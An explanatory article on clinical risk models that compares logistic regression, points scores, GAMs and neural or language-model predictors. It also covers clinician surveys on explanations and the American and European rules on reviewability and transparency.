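# Why clinicians favour simple linear risk models over opaque neural models, and what interpretability gives them

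## Clinical risk models, linear and neural

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, to estimate the probability of an outcome such as death or stroke. Doctors use that probability to help decide whether to admit a patient or start a drug, for example. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) advises developers to begin by naming the decision, the patients, the setting and the people who will use the result.

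Doctors use some of these models in daily practice. CURB-65 is a checklist for pneumonia, with one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. The British Thoracic Society recommends it, and according to *The Usefulness of Confusion, Urea, Respiratory Rate, and Shock Index* it can guide where doctors treat a patient and how intensively. EuroSCORE estimates the chance of dying from heart surgery. The Framingham risk score is based on a study that followed 5,345 American adults for up to 12 years. According to *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*, it predicts a first coronary event from age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes, and such scores help doctors identify people who may benefit from preventive treatment.

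The older clinical risk scores are based on weighted sums. Neural networks can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses, yet they have not displaced these scores. Defenders of the older scores usually point out that anyone can read the weights and compare them with medical knowledge. Critics answer that how well a model performs on new patients matters more than whether anyone can read it.

### The logistic formula

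Most linear models for yes-or-no outcomes are logistic regressions. Van Belle and Van Calster (2015), in *Visualizing Risk Prediction Models*, set out the calculation in two steps. The model multiplies each input x by a fixed coefficient β and adds the results to a constant, the intercept β₀:

z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

It then converts the sum to a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sum z is on the log-odds scale. If p is the risk, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 20%, for example, means odds of 0.25, or one to four. Log-odds can be any number, positive or negative, so the model can add terms without producing a risk below 0% or above 100%.

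Take an invented model for death in hospital:

log-odds = −5.0 + 0.05 × age + 0.9 (if blood pressure is low) + 0.7 (if the patient is confused)

For a 70-year-old with neither sign, the sum is −5.0 + 3.5 = −1.5, which converts to a risk of 18%. Low blood pressure brings the sum to −0.6 and the risk to 35%. If the patient is also confused, the sum is 0.1 and the risk is 52%.

Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. The coefficient for low blood pressure is 0.9, and e^0.9 is about 2.5, so low blood pressure multiplies the odds of death, not the risk, by about 2.5 at every age. The change in risk depends on the patient's starting risk. At age 40, low blood pressure raises the risk from 5% to 11%, a rise of 6 percentage points, compared with 17 points at age 70. Many people find this scale hard to think in. The choice of units adds to the difficulty, because measuring age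 in decades instead of years would change its coefficient from 0.05 to 0.5 without changing any prediction.

The intercept is the log-odds for a patient whose inputs are all zero. Here that would be a newborn with normal blood pressure and no confusion, and nobody would apply the model to such a patient. In practice the intercept sets the general level of risk, and statisticians often adjust it first when they move a model to a hospital with a different death rate.

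### Points scores and nomograms

Doctors don't compute exponentials at the bedside, so developers often convert a model's weights to small whole numbers that can be added by hand. They pick a unit, divide every weight by it and round. *Patient-oriented risk score for predicting death 1 year after myocardial infarction* describes SweDen, a score for heart attack patients that defines one point as the effect of five years of ageing, 0.390 on the model's logarithmic scale. Diabetes has a weight of 0.515, or 1.3 points, which is rounded to 1 and so loses about a quarter of its estimated value.

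The same procedure works for the invented model. If one point equals ten years of age, or 0.5 in log-odds, low blood pressure comes to 1.8 points, which rounds to 2, and confusion comes to 1.4, which rounds to 1. Ages 40 to 49 score 0, ages 50 to 59 score 1, and so on, treating everyone in a band as if their age were at its midpoint.

| Patient | Risk from the full formula | Points | Risk from the points |
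|---|---|---|---|
| 40, low blood pressure | 11% | 2 | 15% |
| 70, neither sign | 18% | 3 | 22% |
| 70, low blood pressure | 35% | 5 | 44% |
| 70, both signs | 52% | 6 | 56% |
| 79, confusion only | 41% | 4 | 32% |

Most of the risks shift by a few percentage points, but the change in how patients are ranked is more serious. The full formula ranks the confused 79-year-old above the 70-year-old with low blood pressure. The points score reverses them because it treats 70 and 79 as the same age, rounds the weight for confusion down, and rounds the weight for low blood pressure up.

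Real scores have the same form. Van Belle and Van Calster reproduce one from the Framingham study for intermittent claudication, which is leg pain on walking caused by narrowed arteries. A 55-year-old man with diabetes, slightly raised blood pressure and a cholesterol of 190 who smokes six cigarettes a day scores 14 points, which a second table converts to a four-year risk of 2%. An 80-year-old man with diabetes, heart disease, hypertension and high cholesterol who smokes 30 cigarettes a day scores 29 points, which converts to a risk of 24%.

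A nomogram avoids the rounding by using a printed chart with one ruler for each input. The user finds the patient's value on each ruler, reads off the points directly above it, adds up the points and finds the risk on a last ruler at the bottom. The longer an input's ruler, the more that input can change the risk. *A generic nomogram for multinomial prediction models* calls the charts too laborious for routine use and recommends them mainly as pictures of how a model works. Points scores are much more common. Of 120 models that *External validation of multivariable prediction models* reviewed, 52% first appeared as simplified scores, 35% as full regressions and 8% as nomograms.

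### Discrimination and calibration

Comparing a simplified model with the original, or either with a neural network, requires a measure of performance. Two properties matter most, and a model can have one without the other.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk, usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If each patient who has the outcome is paired with each patient who does not, the AUC is the proportion of pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who has it (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

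Rounding a model's weights to whole numbers tends to lower its AUC only slightly. *Development and temporal validation of a clinical prediction score*, a study of blood clots after hip fracture surgery, reports an AUC of 0.83 for the full logistic model and 0.81 for the whole-number version. *Development and Temporal Evaluation of a Tiered Clinical–Ultrasound Prediction Model*, on women with acute pelvic pain, separates the effect of rounding from that of cutting continuous measurements into categories, two steps that developers usually take together. Rounding lowered the AUC by only 0.003, and most of the loss came from the earlier step of creating categories. The points assigned in this score were unstable, however. When the developers tested the score's stability, they got the identical set of points at most 0.5% of the time, although the predictions typically moved by only about 3 percentage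 points.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have the outcome. The AUC does not measure calibration. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. A common rule is to choose the more extensive operation when the risk is 10% or higher, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would put every woman below this threshold, even one with an obvious cancer, but the AUC would still be 0.91 because the ranking of patients would not change.

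In a less extreme case, from British heart-disease prevention, *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models on data from 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and a version of the Framingham model 0.776, a trivial difference. If treatment started at a ten-year risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the Framingham version would select 206 because it overestimated risk. Reading its weights would not have exposed the error, because coefficients can have sensible signs and sizes while the general level of risk is wrong for the population. Only outcome data from that population can reveal such an error. Even so, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of heart-surgery models, notes that studies of machine-learning models leave out calibration more often than any other measure.

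### How a neural network computes a risk

A neural network can take the same three inputs as the invented model and finish with the same conversion from log-odds to probability. In between, it computes many weighted sums of the inputs, applies a nonlinear function to each, and passes the results to another layer, which does the same, until one number remains. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, call this "iterative summarization". A common nonlinear function replaces any negative sum with zero. Without a nonlinear step, the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear model.

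Suppose one unit in the first layer computes 0.1 × age + 2 (if blood pressure is low) − 8, and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. At age 40 the result is −4, or −2 with low blood pressure, so the unit outputs zero either way. Low blood pressure raises the output from 0 to 1 at age 70, and from 1 to 3 at age 90. The weight on low blood pressure is always 2, but its effect on the output is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the patient's age. A working network has hundreds or thousands of such units, each with its own weight on blood pressure, and later layers may add one unit's output and subtract another's.

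The weight of 2 on low blood pressure is also arbitrary. Doubling every number inside the unit and halving the weight that the next layer puts on its output would change the weight on low blood pressure to 4 but leave every patient's risk the same. Retraining the network from a different random start can also produce entirely different weights. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) cites this lack of a unique solution as a reason deep models are less transparent. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that training a linear model provably reaches a single solution. Correlated inputs can still make that solution hard to interpret.

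In exchange, the network is flexible enough to learn patterns that nobody suspected. For example, it can learn that low blood pressure is a worse sign in older patients than in younger ones, beyond what the log-odds scale already implies. A logistic regression can represent the same pattern only if its developer adds a term for the combination. A model is opaque if people cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output. This is usually because the model is complex, but a simple formula is also opaque if a company keeps it secret.

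### Generalised additive models

There is a middle course. A generalised additive model, or GAM, keeps the sum but replaces each straight line with a curve:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + …

The curve for age might stay flat until 50 and then climb, while the curve for blood pressure might rise at both ends. Because each curve depends on only one input, one can plot it and read it on its own. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) shows such a plot for deaths in intensive care, using the P/F ratio, a measure of how well oxygen is reaching the blood. The curve is high for patients with a low ratio and low for those with a ratio near 1,000. The plot comes from an Explainable Boosting Machine, which builds each curve from many small decision trees and captures finer detail than the smooth curves of older GAMs.

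GAMs include the simpler models as special cases. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) notes that a GAM is a linear model if every curve is a straight line, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) classes points scores as linear models. These categories are not strict in practice. ATRIA, Rudin and Carlson's example of a points score, predicts stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, and its points for age do not follow a straight line. A plain GAM still cannot represent a combination of inputs that raises risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Some versions add terms for selected pairs of inputs, which can be drawn as coloured grids, but this leaves more pictures to read.

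### Language models and models of whole health records

The models described so far each predict one outcome from a short, hand-picked list of inputs. Two newer kinds of model have neither restriction.

One kind of neural model learns from the sequence of events in millions of health records. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models from the records company Epic and its partners. The models have up to 1 billion parameters and were trained on data from 118 million patients. Comet predicts the next event in a patient's record, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result, a prescription or the passage of time, then the event after that, and so produces a simulated future. The risk of an event is the share of many simulated futures that contain it. If 12 futures out of 100 contain a stroke within three years, the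 risk is 12%. The model contains no formula for stroke, and the same simulations yield risks for any other event in its vocabulary. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes Delphi-2M, a similar model that predicts rates for more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history.

Large language models work from text. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), the model receives a patient's record and a question about what will happen, and returns a probability. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes a language model that also writes a rationale in ordinary prose. Language models without special training ranked last in its comparison. Calibration was harder to fix. After a first round of training on examples, predicted and observed risks still differed by 18 percentage points on average. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good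 outputs, then cut the gap to about 4 points.

These models resemble a points score less than a small neural network does, since they lack even a fixed list of inputs. Clinicians could still study the simulated futures one by one, as Waxler and colleagues suggest, or read the prose rationale, which looks like a colleague's reasoning. But neither gives them a weight for each input, as a points score does, and a fluent rationale may not describe how the model computed its number.

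### What people mean by interpretability

Lipton found that "interpretability" has no agreed technical definition, so whether a rationale or a simulated future makes a model interpretable depends on the definition used. Later papers still differ. *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions* (Lu, Swisher and colleagues, 2023) uses "explainability" for describing a model's parts and "interpretability" for understanding the reasoning behind its prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) nearly swaps the two, using "interpretability" for how the model works overall and "explainability" for the rationale for one patient's result. It is safer to describe the specific property than to rely on either term.

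When a model's weights are readable, each part of it makes sense on its own, a property Lipton calls decomposability. Lu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a breast mass is cancerous from nine features of its cells, each scored from 1 to 10. All the coefficients are positive, ranging from 0.06 for clump thickness to 0.70 for cell division, so a reader can see that a higher score on any feature raises the predicted risk of cancer, and roughly by how much. This works only if the inputs are themselves meaningful. A reader can see the weight on an anonymous blend of forty laboratory values, but has nothing to compare it with.

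A stricter requirement is that a person can work out the prediction from the inputs and the model in reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability, a term *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses. CURB-65 passes easily, while the breast-mass model requires a calculator. A logistic regression with 2,000 inputs fails even though each weight is readable, because nobody can hold the model in mind or work through it at a bedside. Lipton concludes that linear models are not inherently interpretable, and that a big enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The usual contrast between readable linear models and unreadable neural ones therefore partly reflects model size.

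A post-hoc explanation uses a second method to account for a model's output without changing the model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results. The copies closest to the original count most in the fit, and the small model's weights are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. SHAP, another common method, assigns each input a share of the difference between one patient's risk and the average risk. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the patient's risk is 15% and the average is 10%. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medication subtracts 1.

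LIME's list of contributions looks much like one from a logistic regression, which can mislead. A regression calculates its prediction from the contributions it lists, whereas LIME's contributions only approximate the model's behaviour near one patient. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to that patient, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

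### Checking the model and checking a prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguish deciding whether to rely on a model at all from deciding whether to act on one of its predictions. People often conflate the two when they discuss trust, and they hope to use readable weights for both.

Checking the model means judging whether its weights make clinical sense in general. Developers do this before release, and a hospital committee or an outside researcher can do it later. Suppose confusion had a weight of −0.7 in the invented model. Anyone who knows medicine would look for a fault in the data, since confusion in a sick patient is a bad sign. Only one person needs to notice the error once, with no patient waiting, and correcting it protects all later patients.

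A doctor checks individual predictions at the bedside. Suppose the model gives a 70-year-old woman with low blood pressure a risk of 35%. The weights show that her blood pressure added 0.9 to the score, and that without it the risk would be 18%. If the doctor knows that the woman's blood pressure has been low all her life, she has reason to lower her estimate towards 18%. The model does not include this fact, though its weights are not at fault, and the readable sum shows the doctor which term the fact affects. She must make this judgement for each patient, often in a hurry, and she may talk herself out of a correct prediction.

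Finding a wrong sign in a table of coefficients shows that an expert can detect a bad model from its weights. It is poor evidence that a tired doctor with the same table will reject a bad prediction. Testing that requires showing clinicians wrong predictions, with and without the weights, and counting how many they catch.

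## What clinicians use, what they ask for and what regulators require

Before asking whether readable weights help clinicians, it is worth checking whether clinicians really favour the models that have them. Counts of the models in use give a mixed picture. Gray, Page and colleagues, in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, collected 130 papers, published up to March 2024, on decision-support tools that had learned from data and had reached users in some form. The most common methods were these:

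| Method | Papers | How it reaches a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 38 | A weighted sum, converted to a probability |
| Random forest | 25 | The combined answers of many decision trees |
| Gradient boosting | 18 | A sum of many small trees, each correcting the ones before it |
| Proportional hazards | 15 | A weighted sum, converted to a rate of events over time |
| Neural network | 12 | Layers of weighted sums with nonlinear steps between them |
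| Linear regression | 10 | A weighted sum, used as it stands |
| Decision tree | 8 | A single branching series of questions |
| Bayesian network | 8 | Probabilities linked in a diagram |

Logistic regression was the most common method, but only 29% of the papers used it. Neural networks appeared in 9%. Random forests and gradient boosting were more common than neural networks, and both combine too many trees for anyone to follow. Clinicians who use an opaque model for tabular data are therefore probably using trees. Some papers appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together to get a combined share of papers.

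The count is biased in both directions. Gray and colleagues left out any tool that a person could work out by hand, which excludes CURB-65 and most other points scores. They also counted a tool as deployed if its developers had made it public, so an online calculator that nobody visits counts as much as one that a whole health service uses. Commercial products are hard to count. The reviewers could not identify the method behind five tools because the companies had not described it in the papers.

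Points scores make up a much larger share of models in reviews that include them. Just over half of the 120 externally validated models mentioned earlier were first presented as points scores. But a validation study shows only that researchers took an interest in a model, which may never have been used on a ward. The premise that clinicians favour simple linear models concerns how often doctors consult each tool, and neither review measured this.

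A tool may also use a readable model without showing its user how the model works. In Gray and colleagues' review, 96 tools gave a number, which was a probability in 71 of them. About 65 tools put patients into classes, most often levels of risk such as low and high. Only 35 papers explained the rule for assigning the classes, and 17 of those used an arbitrary cut-off. A doctor who sees "high risk" on a screen may not know which inputs mattered or where the cut-off falls, even if the model is a logistic regression.

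### What clinicians say they want

Most clinicians say, when asked, that they would like an explanation of a model's output. For *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator* (2020), Diprose and colleagues sent a survey to 1,315 physicians and received 170 completed replies. The physicians read about a diagnostic dilemma that a risk calculator could resolve, then rated three versions of its output. One version had no explanation, and the other two had different post-hoc explanations. The physicians preferred the explained versions (88%). Those who felt they understood an output were also more likely to trust it and to feel able to explain it to a patient. The explanation method made no difference to what they intended to do.

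The 13% response rate is low, and physicians with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. A bigger limitation is that physicians did not have to give up accuracy to get an explanation, so the 88% figure does not measure how many would accept a less accurate model in exchange for a readable one. The survey also did not offer a linear model as an alternative. Physicians liked the post hoc explanations, which suggests that at least part of the demand is for some explanation of the result, not specifically for published coefficients.

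For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019) interviewed a small group of clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine. The clinicians wanted to know which of a patient's features influenced a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own assessment and justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. A published coefficient could serve both purposes, but so could a short list of influential inputs if it was accurate.

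Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed clinicians who already used a machine-learning system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These clinicians had come to trust the system without a deep understanding of machine learning. Experience with the system, endorsement by experts, evidence of validation and a design that left decisions to clinicians had all helped. Clinicians who had refused to use the system might have given other answers.

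Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found 10 studies that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Explanations raised trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and in the other two raised or lowered it depending on their form. The largest study surveyed 295 physicians at three hospitals in Taiwan, who were more inclined to use AI if they found its results explainable. The smallest had two participants. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in every study. Seven of the ten concerned medical images, where an explanation is often a highlighted area of a scan, which is very different from a linear model's table of coefficients.

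### What clinicians do

A case from Copenhagen suggests that clinicians don't readily follow every model that does well in tests, which makes their stated preferences matter more. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes an opaque system that monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests on their own, and every minute without chest compressions lowers the patient's chance of survival. On recorded calls, the system detected more of the arrests than the dispatchers had, and did so faster.

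A randomised trial then compared dispatchers who saw the alerts with dispatchers who did not. The system again performed well, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many cardiac arrests they recognised. The dispatchers who saw the alerts rarely acted on them adequately, even though they knew how well the system had done in tests.

Wyatt and Altman argued in 1995 that doctors ignore models they do not find credible, and the Copenhagen result fits that argument. But opacity is only one possible reason for the result. The system did not show which part of a conversation had triggered an alert, and it also produced many false alarms, which are hard to avoid when fewer than 1% of calls concern a cardiac arrest. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 calls in 1,000 are real arrests, and that a detector catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other calls. It would raise about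 28 alerts, about 20 of them false. A dispatcher might learn to disregard such a system even if it explained every alert perfectly. Amann and colleagues name lack of trust as a possible cause, but the trial could not separate the effect of the missing explanations from that of the false alarms.

Clinicians who are given explanations often make little use of them. In one study that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, researchers observed physicians and pharmacists using a cancer prescribing tool with five kinds of explanation. Participants generally favoured explanations, but some made decisions without really engaging with them. They found the explanations slow, redundant, too complex or irrelevant to the case. Others looked at an explanation only to confirm what they already thought. In a follow-up study with 41 practitioners, several said they would be reluctant to use such a tool because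 of the mental effort involved.

The surveys overstate how much clinicians will use explanations, at least if we read a preference for explanations as an intention to study them. A doctor may want the reasons to be available for an unusual case and ignore them the rest of the time.

### Why a simple score might be popular

CURB-65 has readable weights, but it is also short, easy to add up, backed by a professional body and familiar from years of use. A doctor who follows it can also cite a guideline if the patient comes to harm. Any of these could explain its popularity, and because they nearly always occur together, researchers cannot tell which ones do from the number of doctors who use such scores.

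Of the possible explanations for regression's popularity, bedside arithmetic is the easiest to assess, and it does not seem to be the whole explanation. Logistic regression was still the most common method in Gray and colleagues' review, which excluded scores that people can add up by hand. But this is weaker evidence of clinicians' preferences than it looks, because developers choose the method and clinicians mostly use what they are given. Developers may use regression because they learned it in training, because it works with small datasets, or because they expect journals and hospitals to accept it.

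QRISK3, the current version of the British heart-disease model described earlier, uses 21 predictors, too many for mental arithmetic, so a computer calculates the result. According to Gray and colleagues, the user sees a ten-year risk as a percentage, the same risk as a number of people in a crowd of 100, and a comparison with a healthy person of the same age, sex and ethnicity. The display shows no coefficients. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends the model. General practitioners who use QRISK3 are therefore not relying on a short list of inputs or on sums they can do themselves, and few can be reading its weights during a consultation. NICE's endorsement and the tool's convenience look like better explanations for its use. But the weights are public, and guideline writers may trust the model partly because specialists can inspect them.

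The survey by Diprose and colleagues comes closest to isolating the wish for reasons. Ease of use and a short list of inputs cannot explain the physicians' preference, because the calculator did the arithmetic in all three versions and only the explanation varied. Habit and endorsement cannot explain it either, because the calculator was hypothetical. The survey cannot show whether the same physicians would choose a linear model over a neural network with a good post-hoc explanation.

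Fear of liability is harder to distinguish from other motives. A doctor worried about being sued would favour a tool that a professional body recommends, but so would a doctor who trusts that body. The clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues wanted to justify their decisions to others, which is compatible with both fear of lawsuits and ordinary professional courtesy. Separating these motives would take an experiment that gave clinicians the same predictions from the same inputs on the same screen, and varied only whether the weights were visible, whether a guideline endorsed the tool, and how accurate it was. Clinicians would then have to trade one advantage for another, and how much they gave up would show how much they value each.

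### The American test of independent review

American law gives developers a reason of their own to make software reviewable. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as one. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of that category. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

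1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information about the patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

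The fourth condition is the closest thing in American law to an interpretability requirement. It concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, and the statute does not require any professional to carry out the review.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance in force since 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions. It is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth condition in other ways. The agency recommends that they tell the professional who the software is for, which patients it covers, what information it takes in and how that information should be obtained. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the software suits her own patients. The output for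 each patient should include relevant details, such as a warning that an expected test result is missing.

The FDA's list does not include coefficients. The agency asks for the listed background "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary", but adds that seeing how the logic applied to the individual patient will help a professional understand a recommendation.

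One of the agency's examples shows how much detail it expects. A program reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and state its purpose, users and overall performance. The program still fails the fourth condition because they do not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record. They also leave out details of the development and validation data, such as how the cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups, and give no information on the key variables behind its recommendations.

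A logistic regression with published weights easily meets the last of these objections and also shows what the inputs are. It doesn't meet the second, because a table of weights doesn't describe the patients whose data were used to fit the model. An opaque model could in principle meet all three, with a post-hoc list of influential inputs in place of the weights. At a public briefing in March 2026, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an agency official said that software built on a language model may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its advice.

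Risk scores have an awkward place in this scheme. The FDA treats a single specific output as a directive, which fails the third condition, and most risk calculators produce exactly one number. The agency deals with this by choosing not to enforce the device rules where a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples show where that leniency ends:

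| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same software predicting an event in the next 24 hours |
| The same cardiovascular software | A version that adds genetic variants without established relevance |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |
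| A care pathway for chronic low back pain | A care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

The examples in these contrasts differ in the kind of data or, more often, the time available, not in how readable the model is. The FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, even if it runs on a logistic regression with three published coefficients. The invented model for death in hospital would face the same problem if a ward used it to decide which patients to rush to intensive care, though it might escape regulation as an aid to planning. Officials said at the briefing that software for intensive-care patients can still qualify for exemption if the decision is not time-critical.

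Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the January revision moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth and left the FDA's overall approach unchanged. The law firm adds that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". At the briefing, officials said that predicting harm within 24 hours does not always disqualify software, so developers have to guess when it does.

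The scheme assumes that a trained professional with enough time and an adequate description will form their own judgement instead of deferring to the software. The FDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, and holds that urgency makes it worse. Its guidance cites one source for this, a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The FDA does not apply the same worry to decisions that aren't urgent, although a doctor with time to spare can also accept a wrong number. When asked which usability tests would show that professionals can review a recommendation independently, an FDA official replied that the agency has no specific recommendations. A developer can therefore meet the condition by supplying the right documents, without showing that they help doctors catch errors.

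### Disclosure by health-record software

A separate American rule, known as HTI-1, covers the electronic health records in which most doctors encounter risk models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, certified software is used in more than 96% of American hospitals and by 78% of office-based physicians. In January 2024, ONC (2024) issued HTI-1, which revised the requirements for decision support in these products.

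Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a readmission score, has had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. These include who built and paid for the tool, whom it is for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developers will maintain it. People often call this list a model card and compare it to a food label. Like the FDA, ONC asked mainly about origin and performance, so a developer could complete the card without publishing any of the model's coefficients.

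That duty ends on 28 December, when HTI-5, a rule ONC finalised in October 2026, removes both the 31 facts and a related duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC dropped 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, after proposing to drop 34, but still removed the model cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it made the proposal. In the final rule, ONC added that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment.

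In 2024 the government expected clinical users to assess algorithms for "fairness, appropriateness, validity, effectiveness, and safety". In 2026 it concluded that they were not doing so. A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that the cards had always been mainly for the committees that buy software and monitor its safety, not for clinicians. The cards could have been useful to these committees even if few clinicians read them. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement.

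The decision is in tension with the FDA's policy. The FDA leaves some software unregulated because professionals can review its basis, while ONC, in the same government department, has dropped a disclosure duty partly because professionals seldom looked at the information. The practical effect may be smaller than this suggests, since developers who want to stay outside the FDA's rules still have reason to publish much of the same information, and hospitals can demand it in their contracts. But Nonalgorithmic warns that many tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves the federal rule against discrimination as the only federal minimum for them.

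### The European rules for high-risk systems

The European Union has taken a different approach. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device's safety. It does the same for software that evaluates emergency calls, such as the Copenhagen detector. Developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. If the system can provide information that helps to explain its output, the instructions must describe that too.

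This does not require the use of readable models. The phrase about explaining output applies only where relevant, and a hospital could use evidence of calibration to interpret a risk of 30% without knowing how the model arrived at it. Amann and colleagues report that, in an earlier document, the European Commission's expert group on AI similarly considered explainability useful but not necessary for a trustworthy system. Developers of unexplained systems had to provide other forms of transparency, such as documentation of the data and open communication about limits.

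The Act expects more of the person overseeing the system than the American rules do. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The developer must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The FDA treats automation bias as a reason to regulate urgent software more strictly. The Act instead relies on trained overseers who know about the bias to resist it, including during emergency calls, when a dispatcher may have seconds to decide.

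The Act originally scheduled these duties to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

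## The case for models whose weights can be read

Neither American nor European law requires developers to publish a model's weights, so people who want doctors to use readable models have to argue for them on clinical grounds. Some were already doing this in the 1990s, when doctors ignored most of the models that researchers published.

### Credibility and evidence

In *Prognostic models*, Wyatt and Altman (1995) asked why doctors routinely used so few of the hundreds of models that appeared every year. They named two exceptions, the Glasgow coma scale, which grades a patient's level of consciousness, and APACHE III, which scores how ill an intensive-care patient is. They cited evidence against the claim, which some doctors might make, that doctors predict better than any formula. They believed that most models lacked clinical credibility, and that few developers had shown that their models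 could support decisions about care.

"However accurate a model is in statistical terms", they wrote, doctors will be reluctant to use it unless they believe in it. They listed several conditions for that belief. Developers should test every clinically relevant fact as a possible input; leaving smoking out of a model for heart attacks, for example, would be foolish. Doctors should be able to collect the inputs reliably and in time. Developers should avoid arbitrary cut-offs, since a melanoma 3.9 mm thick is hardly different from one of 4 mm. The calculation should be simple, and doctors should be able to see how the model is built and find its predictions sensible.

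They gave a legal reason for this last condition. They argued that unless it was met, the law would not treat a doctor accused of negligence as a "learned intermediary", a professional who applies her own judgement before a product affects the patient. They concluded that "black box" models such as neural networks were less suitable for clinical use.

Even a simple score may not meet all these conditions. CURB-65 is easy to add up because it ignores age until 65 and then adds a point, which is the kind of threshold Wyatt and Altman warned against. Their preference for models that need no computer is also dated, because software now does the arithmetic for tools such as QRISK3.

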